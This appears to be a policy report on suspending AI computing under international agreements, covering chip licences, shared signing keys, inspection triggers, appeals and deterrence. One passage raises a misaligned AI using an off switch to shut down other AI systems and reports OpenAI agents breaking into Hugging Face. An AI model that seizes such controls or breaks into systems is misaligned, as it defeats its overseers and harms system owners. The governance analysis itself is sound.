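The simplest method is to order the operator to stop, if the operator will obey. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 because the US government had ordered it to suspend foreigners' access, and this required no special feature in the chips. If a developer rents its computing, the data centre's owner can suspend the developer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates account suspension as ready for use now. But the customer may move to a provider in a less strict country, and suspension does not work against developers that own their machines.

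Cutting the power stops every chip, even if the operator would have ignored an order to shut down. A training run loses only the work done since its last saved copy, so it can resume later with little harm. But the electricity usually comes through the host state's grid, and large sites have batteries and generators. To be sure of cutting the power, inspectors would need their own people at the switches, and soldiers could remove them.

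Cutting the outside network cables prevents users and remote staff from reaching the machines, but a training run with its data already on site can continue. By slowing the connections between groups of chips, inspectors could suspend large training runs while leaving a chatbot running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry users' questions and replies, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during ordinary training. This restraint is weakening, however. Ansari reports that start-ups have begun training models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

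Inspectors could also remove network switches or other essential parts and store them abroad. At a site with 100,000 chips, technicians might need days or weeks to remove the parts, and just as long to reinstall them. But unlike sealing disconnected racks, removing parts would force a host state that seized the building to find replacements before it could use the chips fully.

Withholding spare parts and software updates takes effect over months or years, which is too slow to stop a training run that takes a month. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of a site's 100,000 chips failed each year and the operator could not replace them, 95,000 would still work after twelve months.

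No inspectorate has yet suspended a large AI site, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Means | How fast use stops | How use resumes | Who controls it | If the host state seizes the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the operator | Minutes to hours, if the operator obeys | The government lifts the order | Host state or the owner's home government | A foreign order has no effect |
| Cutting power | Seconds to days, depending on backup supplies | Reconnect and restart from saved work | Usually the host state | The state restores power |
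| Cutting outside network links | At once for users; training may continue | Reconnect | Host state and network companies | The state reconnects or works on site |
| Removing parts | Days or weeks | Reinstall the parts and inspect again | Whoever stores the parts | The state must find replacements |
| Withholding spares and updates | Months or years | Resume deliveries | Manufacturers and their governments | Chips run until they wear out |
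| Operating licences | When the current licences expire | Issue new ones | Whoever holds the signing keys | Chips run until expiry, or longer if the state defeats the lock |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates controls over a whole data centre as highly ready, meaning that they face no technological hurdle. It gives controls built into the chips its lowest rating, which is for ideas without a working prototype. A halt in the next few years would therefore depend mostly on people at the site.

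### How an operating licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. The chip stores a number that identifies it and the licence issuer's public key, neither of which the chip's owner can easily alter. The issuer keeps the matching private key secret. The chip can use the public key to check the issuer's signature, but only someone with the private key can produce one.

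The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, the amount of work the chip may do, a serial number and the issuer's signature. Before accepting it, the chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. The last check prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The chip then adds the permitted work to a counter, which falls as the chip runs. The chip stops when the counter reaches zero and cannot restart until the owner supplies another valid licence.

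Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

A licence could instead expire on a fixed date, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not set back. A licence that limits the amount of work needs only a secure counter, but it stays valid until it is used up. A state could therefore seize a site, spend months preparing a training run, and only then use the licence.

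*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that owners could receive the chips' licence on physical media as well as over the internet, so they could still renew it at a site kept offline for security.

When chips need licences that expire, the issuer can stop them by declining to sign the next licence. It does not have to send a stop signal, which matters because, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, no signal will reliably reach a chip in an unknown place if its owner shields it and keeps it offline. An inspectorate can therefore let permission lapse on suspicion, as conditional use requires. Restoring permission takes only a new signature, once the parties agree to give one.

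Owners might stockpile licences to prepare for a dispute. Before signing more, the issuer could ask for proof that a chip had used its earlier licences. Harack and colleagues suggest tying each renewal to a fresh exchange with the chip, so that owners could not request renewals early. A late request could then lead to an inspection. But AI chips often break down, so a missing request would be poor evidence of cheating.

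### What present chips can do

Companies already sell processors with features that only a licence can unlock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to activate extra functions. That system protects Intel's revenue, so its engineers did not have to plan for a government that had seized thousands of processors.

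The H100 also has some of the features a licence needs. When it starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and it rejects older versions. In 2024, Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documents that the chip had the main security features for a basic licence, though he could not tell how much secure memory was free for recording used licences. He estimated that engineers could build a first demonstration in three months, and that an update could bring licensing to new and existing chips within a year. He thought the task was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some gaming chips in 2021.

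In April 2026, Ansari still listed off switches among ideas that need research and lack working prototypes. Nvidia would have to write and sign the update for its chips, and it opposes the idea. Owners would also have to install the update, which Petrie suggests making a condition of buying more chips.

Separate devices could control chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues also consider locks on whole racks or groups of racks. Rack locks don't require redesigning the chip, but a state that seized the site might easily bypass a simple one.

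Petrie's 2025 design for new chips would spread thousands of small circuits across each chip. Each circuit would check its own licences and control an operation the chip needs. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a per cent of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip, and then repeat this on every other chip.

The drawback of secure controls on chips is that they would take years to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that widespread use would take another 4 years. Manufacturers would keep selling chips without the controls during those 5.5 to 8 years.

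Petrie designed the circuits mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A state working openly on chips it has seized is harder to stop. Ansari argues that the IAEA's standard for nuclear material, under which inspectors can detect tampering, is the right one. This is sensible while inspectors still have access. After an open seizure, everyone already knows about the breach, so what matters is how long the circuits keep the chips locked.

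### How much a seized site could still compute

Even a perfect lock leaves the host state with whatever time remains on the licences:

computing still possible = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time left

A site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second if the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak. It would take about 7 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which an American order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

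A state that seized the site with 30 days left on its licences could therefore start and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With one day left, it could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still more than three times the draft treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues assume two and a half times as much useful work per chip as these figures do, which would shorten the 10²⁶ FLOP run to less than 12 days.

The state would choose when to seize the site, and the best moment would be just after a licence renewal. Plans for a seizure should therefore assume that the full length of a licence remains, not the average time left. The state might also take over a permitted training run that was nearly complete. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP was 97 per cent done, the state could finish it in one more day, then copy the model and use it elsewhere.

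To keep this site below 10²⁴ FLOP after a seizure, its licences would have to last less than 7 hours. A site twice as large would need licences that last half as long.

Such short licences would make ordinary faults more disruptive, because a broken cable stops new licences from reaching a chip just as a refused renewal does. Petrie therefore recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. To keep running through a three-day outage that could start at any time, an operator's chips must always have at least three days of permission left. A state that seized the example site could then perform at least 10²⁵ FLOP before the licences ran out. Better backup links would reduce this amount by letting the operator plan for shorter outages.

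Even rare renewal failures could also stop chips often in a large data centre. Suppose one renewal in a million fails. If 100,000 chips renewed once a day, a chip would stop about every ten days. If they renewed every hour, more than two would stop each day. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt training across thousands of chips. Operators could avoid most of these stops by renewing early enough to try again, but this again means that the chips always have some authorised time left.

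One compromise would be to set the length of each licence by what the chips can do. Tightly connected chips suited to large training runs would get short licences, and small groups of chips with slow outside links would get longer ones. A fault in the licensing system would then be less likely to cut off the public's access to AI services.

An expired licence could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which chips without a valid licence fall back to 1 per cent of their normal performance. This would leave an honest operator with some computing capacity during an outage. But at 1 per cent, the example site would still match 1,000 chips running at full speed, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. On a large site, the remaining speed would have to be much lower, or the suspension would have to be short.

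Power cuts would matter more with licensed chips. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip restarts, so a seized site that lost its electricity would also lose the rest of its licences. Outsiders who controlled the electricity supply might exploit this. An honest operator would also need new licences for every chip before it could resume work after an ordinary blackout.

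### Who holds the keys

If one government holds the only signing key, it can stop the chips without consulting anyone. It can do so because of broken seals, or to win an unrelated trade dispute. Splitting the authority to sign among several parties reduces this danger. If there are *n* key holders and the chips need signatures from any *k* of them, then

refusals needed to stop the chips = *n* − *k* + 1

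With five key holders, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Keys a thief must steal | Lost keys the system can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

If all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chips. A country that cheats then cannot rely on its allies to keep its site running, but every key holder can demand favours in return for its signature. Harack and colleagues add that the places where the parties store their keys become targets, because destroying any one of the five would prevent all future licences. If only three must sign, no single party can stop the chips for bad reasons, but one country's well-founded suspicion is not enough to stop them either, and three allies can license one another's violations.

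If the United States and China were the only key holders, a licence could require either one signature or both. If one were enough, each country could license its own chips and the rule would restrain neither. If both were required, each could stop the other's chips at will, as under Plan A. A third key holder would allow a rule of two signatures out of three. Each country would then need another party's signature to run its own chips, and could stop the other's only if the third party also refused to sign. The third party would decide every dispute between them, so both countries would have reason to put pressure on it.

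Under expiring licences, the chips stop if the key holders disagree or one of them fails to respond, because the licence runs out without being renewed. Chips could instead run until enough parties signed an order to stop. A deadlock would then leave them running, and an operator could also keep them running by blocking the order from reaching them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that carry lasting rules. A chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks, and it would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, had signed. If relations between the parties broke down, the old rules would stay in force. This would reassure a country that feared losing its influence as it fell behind in AI. However, the chips would not let one party act on a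 new suspicion until enough of the others agreed to change the rules. For conditional use, the parties would still need licences or some other way to stop a particular site.

Ansari calls joint control of training runs speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers have not settled how to choose the key holders or what should happen when one does not respond. Letting the run continue briefly at reduced speed would give the parties time to find out whether the key holder failed to respond on purpose, but it would also let a seized site keep running for that time.

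The effect of a seizure also depends on where the keys are held. Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspected state runs the licensing system and the other side watches every licence it issues. This avoids foreign control, but the state can leave the agreement with all its chips working. If the keys are held abroad, a state that leaves loses the use of its chips, at least until it defeats the locks.

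### Is an off switch a security hole?

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor, or hidden means of access, in the H20. Nvidia had made this chip for Chinese data centres, within the limits of American export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reported the regulator's claim that the backdoor could work as a remote kill switch. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that any such feature existed, and MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that he was repeating an earlier denial.

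In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber also rejected proposals to require such switches. He called the switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of one could shut down a whole system. His main precedent was the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but gave the US government a way to read them. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Reber also compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

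Some of this criticism applies only to secret or badly designed switches. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for designs that are fully open to inspection, so that every party can look for flaws. In Petrie's main 2025 design, the chip stores only a public key, so a thief who read it could not forge a licence without also stealing the issuers' private keys. Petrie would divide those keys among several parties, keep backups in different places, and use different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft would not unlock them all.

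The parking brake comparison is harder to answer, because conditional use deliberately takes the final say away from the owner. A switch that the owner controlled would be useless for this purpose. Supporters of conditional use can at least limit which machines have such a switch. Reber mentions medical scanners and air-traffic radar, but licensing could leave these out. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. But the risk grows as hospitals and other essential services come to rely on AI that runs in data centres. Petrie acknowledges that the chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys.

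The attacker might be an AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which supports building an off switch, lists as an open question how to keep a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, from using the switch to shut down other AI systems. Such an attack seems less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An issuer could keep its keys offline and require people to approve each batch of licences, but this would be slow if the licences lasted only hours.

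An open design also does not prove that a delivered chip matches it. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine every transistor in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample, which would probably reveal a widespread change but could miss a few altered chips. Chinese buyers already face this problem, which is why Reber's denial could not settle the dispute over the H20. They have to trust Nvidia that the chip has no hidden switch, and giving China a key to a declared switch would not change that.

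## When should use be suspended, and what should it take to resume?

Inspectors should immediately suspend use of the smallest group of chips that includes all those in doubt, and tell the operator within a day what evidence will allow use to resume. Governments can agree on most of that evidence before any dispute begins. American aviation officials had to work it out after they grounded 171 airliners in January 2024, and the planes stayed on the ground for at least 18 days while officials settled on an inspection that took about a day.

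Existing proposals for AI agreements contain plenty of measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals, and one of its sources lists up to a hundred policies. But an operator also needs to know which event will lead to which measure. The War on the Rocks article on the 1963 test ban talks recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues mostly leaves the choice of response to its Executive Council.

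### Matching the response to the evidence

The response should depend on how likely the event is to have an innocent cause and how much forbidden work the chips could do while inspectors investigate. The schedule below is an illustration. Three of its limits come from Scher and colleagues, who give a country 36 hours to acknowledge another country's concern, 5 days to answer it, and 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection. The three-day limit is a guess.

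| Event | Common innocent cause | Immediate response | If nobody resolves it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator misses a report | Clerical delay | Extra checks; 36 hours to reply | After 5 days, no new training runs |
| A camera or meter fails | Ordinary breakdown | An inspector watches in person | After 3 days, the chips it covered stop |
| A seal breaks | Careless repair | That rack stops | After 5 days, the racks connected to it stop |
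| Two records contradict each other | Software fault | That workload stops, and the operator saves a copy | After 5 days, the whole group of chips stops |
| The operator refuses access | Danger to staff, or a secret in view | The area that inspectors cannot see stops | After 24 hours, the site closes |
| A state supplies intelligence | Mistake or invention | Inspectors visit within 24 hours | The response depends on what they find, or on a refusal |

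The chips can keep running after a missed report or a failed camera because other monitoring still covers them. If several instruments fail in the same week, inspectors can no longer rely on that coverage and should respond as they would to a refusal of access.

Refusal ranks above a broken seal or a contradictory record as a reason to suspend use because the operator chooses to refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could let inspectors presume a violation when a party refuses to co-operate, as nuclear inspectors can, and could also make the refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would then not have to prove what they had been kept from seeing. The operator may still have a good reason to refuse, such as a fire or a military secret, so it should be allowed to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. For example, it might cover its screens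 or let inspectors choose a few racks to examine.

Intelligence from a state is the hardest kind of evidence to rank. It may be real evidence of a forbidden training run or it may be fabricated, and the state may refuse to reveal its source. The safest course is to let intelligence trigger an inspection but not a suspension. A tip that names particular racks is still very useful because inspectors can go straight to them.

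### Who may decide

Inspectors on site know the facts best and can act within minutes, but their incentives can bias their decisions. If their superiors would blame them for missing a violation but not for an unnecessary closure, they will close sites too readily. An inspector who depends on the host state for a visa may wait too long to close one.

A council that decides by majority has more authority, but its member governments tend to vote with their allies, and the council can be slow to act. The IAEA's Board found Iran in violation of its safeguards obligations in June 2025 but did not refer that finding to the Security Council until September 2026. If any one party can order a suspension, it can close a competitor's site the week before the competitor finishes a new model.

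Suspending use automatically avoids delay and favouritism, but a saboteur could shut down compliant machines by cutting a seal or sending false meter readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution with monitoring systems that can also enforce the rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Requiring several approvals protects operators from abuse, but it is too slow for a large site, which could complete a forbidden run in the first few hours.

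A rule could combine these methods by letting each decision-maker stop chips for a different length of time. Inspectors, or an automatic rule, might stop them for up to three days. A small panel could extend the stop to fourteen days, and only the council could extend it further. Scher and colleagues use the same idea for changes to the rules. In an emergency, the head of their technical body could lower the limit on training runs immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

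The accused government should have no vote on extending a stop at its own site, because a government that was cheating could vote against the extension and wait for the stop to end after three days. But in an agreement between just the United States and China, that would leave the accuser to decide alone. Each government could instead name one member of the panel, and those two members could choose a third from another country.

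### A grounded airliner and a reactor that kept running

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 about three miles above Oregon, as Fortune (2024) reported. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded most aircraft of that model the next day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) prohibited each affected aircraft from flying until it had passed an inspection. The FAA could act without finding a fault in every aircraft because the dangerous condition was "likely to exist or develop" in others of the same design.

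Boeing proposed an inspection method within a week. On 12 January, the FAA (2024) decided it needed more data before approving the method, and required inspections of 40 aircraft. On 24 January, the FAA (2024) approved a fixed list of tasks. Mechanics had to inspect particular bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine the door panels and dozens of related parts, retighten fasteners and correct any damage. The aviation news site AVweb reported that the work would take 12 to 24 hours per aircraft, and that Alaska Airlines planned to resume flights two days after the approval.

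The FAA handled each aircraft's return to service separately from its case against Boeing. An aircraft could fly again once it had passed inspection, while Boeing remained under investigation and could not expand production until it had fixed its quality control. An inspectorate could likewise let a rack in a data centre run again once inspectors had accounted for every chip in it, even if the inquiry into who broke the seal took months.

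A fault in shared equipment could ground data centres in a similar way. If researchers found a way to deceive a camera used at hundreds of sites, all of them would come under suspicion at once. Closing them all could stop much of the world's AI computing. Inspectors could instead stand in for the cameras, starting at the largest sites, if the inspectorate had enough spare staff.

American reactor law requires stronger evidence than Popper, who would have stopped use on reasonable suspicion. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspend a licence immediately if public health or safety requires it. The operator has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. It can also ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect, on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations,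 or error" and lacks adequate evidence. The operator must support this claim with some evidence, and the NRC's staff then have 5 days to reply. The staff bear the burden of persuading the presiding officer, who cannot pause the order in the meantime.

The NRC came close to using this power in 2001. It had asked operators of reactors whose lid nozzles were prone to cracking to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted to run until the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but never issued it, because the operator agreed to take extra precautions and stop by 16 February. The inspection then found cracks in five of the plant's 69 nozzles, according to the trade magazine ENR. It also found severe, unexpected corrosion of the lid.

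The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had in practice required "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut a plant down. By the agency's own standard, a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough. Richard Meserve (2003), who chaired the Commission, rejected this conclusion on its behalf in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, saying that an order does not require absolute proof and that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern that ruled out running until February. The cracks were of the size and type the staff had predicted.

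Meserve also thought it unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they had not known about. That is a reasonable defence, but it also shows the weakness of letting a plant run because experts have calculated the risk of one known fault. The calculation leaves out any fault nobody has thought to look for. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, later found that the NRC had proposed nothing to improve how it decides whether to shut a plant, and it recommended specific guidance and a well-defined process for such decisions.

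### What an operator can prove

After a seal breaks, an operator can show that every chip is present, that the cables are the approved ones, and that a technician's record matches the video from the door. It can also let inspectors repeat a random sample of the rack's recorded work and question the staff. But it cannot show that nothing improper happened while nobody was watching. Iraq had a similar problem when it could not prove that it had poured away all its anthrax.

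The operator can, however, put a limit on what might have happened. Suppose the rack holds 72 chips and inspectors last saw the seal intact a week earlier. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, the most the rack could have computed is

72 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 604,800 seconds = about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP

This is just over 4 per cent of the largest training run their draft would allow. An agreement could let the rack restart if the unexplained computing was below a set amount and the other checks found nothing wrong. Inspectors would have to keep a running total, because 23 such gaps would allow enough computing for a forbidden run.

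The burden of proof can then shift between the parties. To stop the chips, the inspectorate would only have to name an event on the agreed schedule. The operator would then have to open the site and supply all the evidence listed for that event. After that, the inspectorate would have to name the check the operator had failed or let the chips restart. Punishment, unlike suspension, would require a finding that somebody had broken the rules.

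Deadlines make this presumption in favour of reopening effective, because they prevent inspectors from keeping a site closed by repeatedly asking for more documents. Inspectors might have 24 hours to send the operator the list, another 24 hours to arrive after the operator invites them, and five days to finish. If they missed the last deadline, the chips would restart with closer monitoring. The time should count only while the operator gives full access, so that the operator cannot avoid verification by stalling until the deadline passes.

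The list should contain checks that can be completed. In 2021, Japan's nuclear regulator barred the Tokyo Electric Power Company from moving fuel or loading it into the reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*. The ban, imposed because of lax safety measures, lasted more than two years. The Independent's *TEPCO's operational ban is lifted* reported that the regulator ended it after inspections and meetings had shown "sufficient improvement". In the ban's final weeks, the regulator's chairman visited the site and met the company's president, according to the industry group JAIF.

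Nobody can predict how long a company will take to improve enough. The ban did less damage than it might have because the plant had already been offline since 2012 (DW, *Japan allows world's biggest nuclear plant to restart*, 2023). A working data centre closed for two years could lose most of its customers. If the problem is the operator's carelessness, the inspectorate could reopen the site with resident inspectors, paid for by the operator, and remove them once the operator's conduct had improved.

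The NRC also had to decide whether Davis-Besse could restart before it could be certain that the plant's management had improved. In March 2004, the NRC (2004) found that the planned corrections should work if the operator carried them out properly, but many were so recent that inspectors could not yet evaluate their effect. The NRC let the plant restart that month, after it had been closed for two years.

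### False alarms and their cost

As an illustration, suppose that inspectors test 500 honest sites once a week and that the test wrongly accuses a site once in every thousand tests:

500 sites × 52 weeks × 0.001 = 26 mistaken suspensions a year

Any one site would have a false alarm about once every 19 years, but inspectors would close a compliant site somewhere in the world every two weeks.

In a second illustration, renting a chip costs 2 dollars an hour, and a suspension stops 100,000 chips for 14 days:

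100,000 chips × 336 hours × $2 = about $67 million

The price is an assumption, and the cost rises in proportion to it. The figure also leaves out lost customers and delays to new models, which may matter more to a company in a close race. If all 26 mistaken suspensions hit sites of this size, they would cost about $1.75 billion a year.

A second test before closure would reduce both figures. Suppose it takes a day and clears nine out of ten sites that the first test wrongly flagged. Inspectors could let a site keep running that day or suspend it until the result arrives.

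| Rule | Mistaken 14-day closures a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Close after the first alarm | 26 | $1.75 billion |
| Keep running during the second test | 2.6 | $175 million |
| Stop during the second test | 2.6, plus about 23 one-day stops | $287 million |

Suspending use during the second test costs $112 million a year more than letting the sites run, but otherwise a site this large would have a day in which it could complete a forbidden run. For large sites, the extra cost seems worthwhile. Small groups of chips can do much less in a day, so they could keep running during the test.

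The second test must use different evidence from the first, because a faulty meter used in both would cause the same error twice. Even an independent second test will miss some violations. If each test independently catches 90 per cent of violations, only 81 per cent will be caught by both. Inspectors should therefore keep a closer watch for a while on any site that fails the first test and passes the second.

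Most sites that fail a first test would probably be innocent. Suppose that two more sites really do cheat during the year and the first test catches both. There would then be 28 alarms, and only one in 14 would be correct. Stopping a site on such weak evidence can still be worthwhile if a violation would do enough harm:

break-even harm = cost of the stop ÷ chance of a violation

A one-day stop costs $4.8 million, so it is worthwhile if it would prevent more than about $67 million of harm when the violation is real. A 14-day closure based only on the first alarm would have to prevent about $940 million. People who fear that one forbidden model could end in catastrophe will consider both figures tiny, while those who expect such a model to be only slightly better than existing ones will consider most suspensions a waste. Better tests will not settle that disagreement.

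### Services that cannot stop

A facility facing suspension might run models that a hospital uses to read scans or an electricity company uses to forecast demand. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires countries that attack or sabotage a dangerous project to minimise harm to essential services where practical. Its article on verifying chip use has no similar requirement for ordinary shutdowns.

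The simplest protection is a backup at another site. During the 737-9 grounding, Alaska and United cancelled hundreds of flights, and United expected to lose money that quarter, according to Fortune. Passengers could still travel on other aircraft, but a hospital that relies on one data centre may have no alternative unless its supplier has arranged and tested one. The backup should also use different monitoring equipment, so that one faulty camera design does not cast doubt on both sites.

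Operators could also reserve a small group of chips for essential services. These chips would have their own seals and slow connections to the outside, and would run only models that inspectors had approved. Inspectors could then close the rest of the site and leave the reserve running.

Operators could use any exemption to avoid suspension. A company could put a little hospital work in every group of chips and then argue that inspectors could not safely stop any of them. To prevent this, operators should have to register essential services in advance and keep them in the reserve. Running an unregistered service on chips outside the reserve would not exempt those chips from suspension.

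### Appeals, compensation and false accusations

An appeal should be quick, and the chips should stay off until the panel decides. American reactor law follows this pattern, but it sets no fixed deadline for the presiding officer, who must only rule "expeditiously". If the officer rules for the operator, the reactor still stays shut until the NRC, which issued the order, agrees. An international agreement should avoid both features by giving its appeal panel a deadline of perhaps ten days and the power to restart the chips itself. The panel should also publish its reasons, leaving out secrets, so that other operators can learn what is required of them.

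Operators who co-operate should receive compensation for a closure if inspectors find no violation. The loss could ruin a small company, but it is easy to share among all the sites. In the first illustration, 26 closures of 14 days each add up to 364 lost days, out of the 182,500 that the 500 sites could have run. If the sites were equally large, a levy of 0.2 per cent on the value of their computing would cover the rental value of the lost time. With a second test, the levy could be much smaller.

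Full compensation would make operators careless about seals and records. The fund could therefore pay nothing when the operator caused the alarm, for instance by failing to log a repair, and otherwise pay only the rental value of the chips. It could not restore a lead a company lost to a rival during the closure.

That lead gives rivals a reason to make false accusations. An agreement could require an accuser to show its evidence to the inspectorate in confidence, and to pay the costs if it had lied. It should not have to pay for honest mistakes, because governments would then keep uncertain warnings to themselves. A government with several unfounded accusations on its record might instead need a second country to support its next one.

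To protect countries from harassment, Scher and colleagues would have both the accused and the accuser approve the members of a challenge inspection team, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The accused could delay an inspection by withholding approval, so the parties would need to agree on a list of inspectors beforehand. A cheating country could also use up the 20 inspections by provoking false alarms early in the year. The limit would be safer if it counted only accusations that proved unfounded, and if the inspectorate could still investigate alarms from its own equipment even after the limit was reached.

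## Can the condition be enforced against a state that refuses inspection or hides facilities?

Outsiders could probably enforce the condition against a state that imports its chips and has no large hidden stock of them. Enforcing it against the United States or China would be much harder. Neither country could be sure of finding a secret 10,000-chip site in the other's territory, and such a site could exceed the draft treaty's limit on training runs in about three days.

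### A small model of deterrence

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a state gains *G* if it breaks the rule and nobody notices. With probability *p*, outsiders come to suspect it. The state can then admit inspectors, who find the violation and cost it a loss of *L*, or refuse them and suffer a loss of *R*. It chooses the smaller loss, so on average it can expect to gain

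(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × (the smaller of *L* and *R*)

If complying gains and costs nothing, the state does best to comply when this total is zero or less, which happens when

*p* ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + the smaller of *L* and *R*)

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, the results are:

| Loss from refusing (*R*) | What a suspected violator does | Chance of suspicion needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | 91% |
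| 3 | Refuses | 77% |
| 5 | Either | 67% |
| 8 | Admits inspectors | 67% |

Automatic suspension increases the penalty for refusing inspection. In the example, raising that penalty from 1 to 5 lets outsiders deter the state with much weaker detection, but raising it further has no effect because the violator would admit the inspectors instead. Outsiders could then increase the penalty for a proven violation, but they would have to keep the penalty for refusal at least as high, or the violator would go back to refusing.

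Deterrence fails if the gain from a violation is overwhelming. If *G* were 1,000 and the smaller loss 5, outsiders would need a 99.5 per cent chance of suspecting the violation to deter it. A government might see so large a gain if it expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance. If it expected to lose control of the system, it might see no gain and not need deterring. Deterrence also fails if the state can restart suspended chips on its own, because it then loses little by refusing inspection, whatever the agreement's terms.

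Honest states also risk exposing military or commercial secrets when they admit inspectors. If that risk outweighs the consequences of refusing, even an honest state will refuse, and outsiders can no longer treat refusal as evidence of guilt. Better protection for secrets would therefore make refusal stronger evidence of guilt.

Game theorists have studied similar problems, called "inspection games", since the early 1960s. In the simplest version, inspections use up resources, and a violator who is caught just receives a penalty. The other player would comply if inspections were certain, which would make them a waste, and would cheat if there were none. Both players therefore end up choosing at random, and the inspector inspects just often enough to make cheating and complying equally attractive. That rate is the same threshold as in the model above. A heavier penalty reduces how often the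 inspector needs to inspect but doesn't change how often the other player cheats.

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does better by announcing its policy and binding itself to follow it. If it commits to looking slightly more often than the threshold, the other player's best choice is to comply. Automatic suspension is such a commitment because it prevents the inspectorate from overlooking a suspicious event to avoid a quarrel. But an inspectorate cannot choose how likely it is to suspect a hidden site, because that depends on how well it can detect one.

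False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalise states that comply too. If honest states in the example lost an average of 1 to mistaken suspensions, the chance of suspicion needed to deter a violator would rise from 67 to 73 per cent.

### When a state refuses inspection or seizes a site

If a state refuses inspection, outsiders can withhold new chips, spare parts and, if the chips need them, operating licences. TSMC's factories and ASML's machines are not the only bottlenecks in the supply of new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Even the United States would struggle to replace Taiwanese and South Korean supplies, but Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to cut off the United States because they rely on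 its military support.

Large groups of chips need constant attention. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians can fix many common faults by reseating a connector or cleaning a cable, and they can take parts from other machines. A parts embargo would therefore make a seized site less reliable, but the site could probably keep running for months or years.

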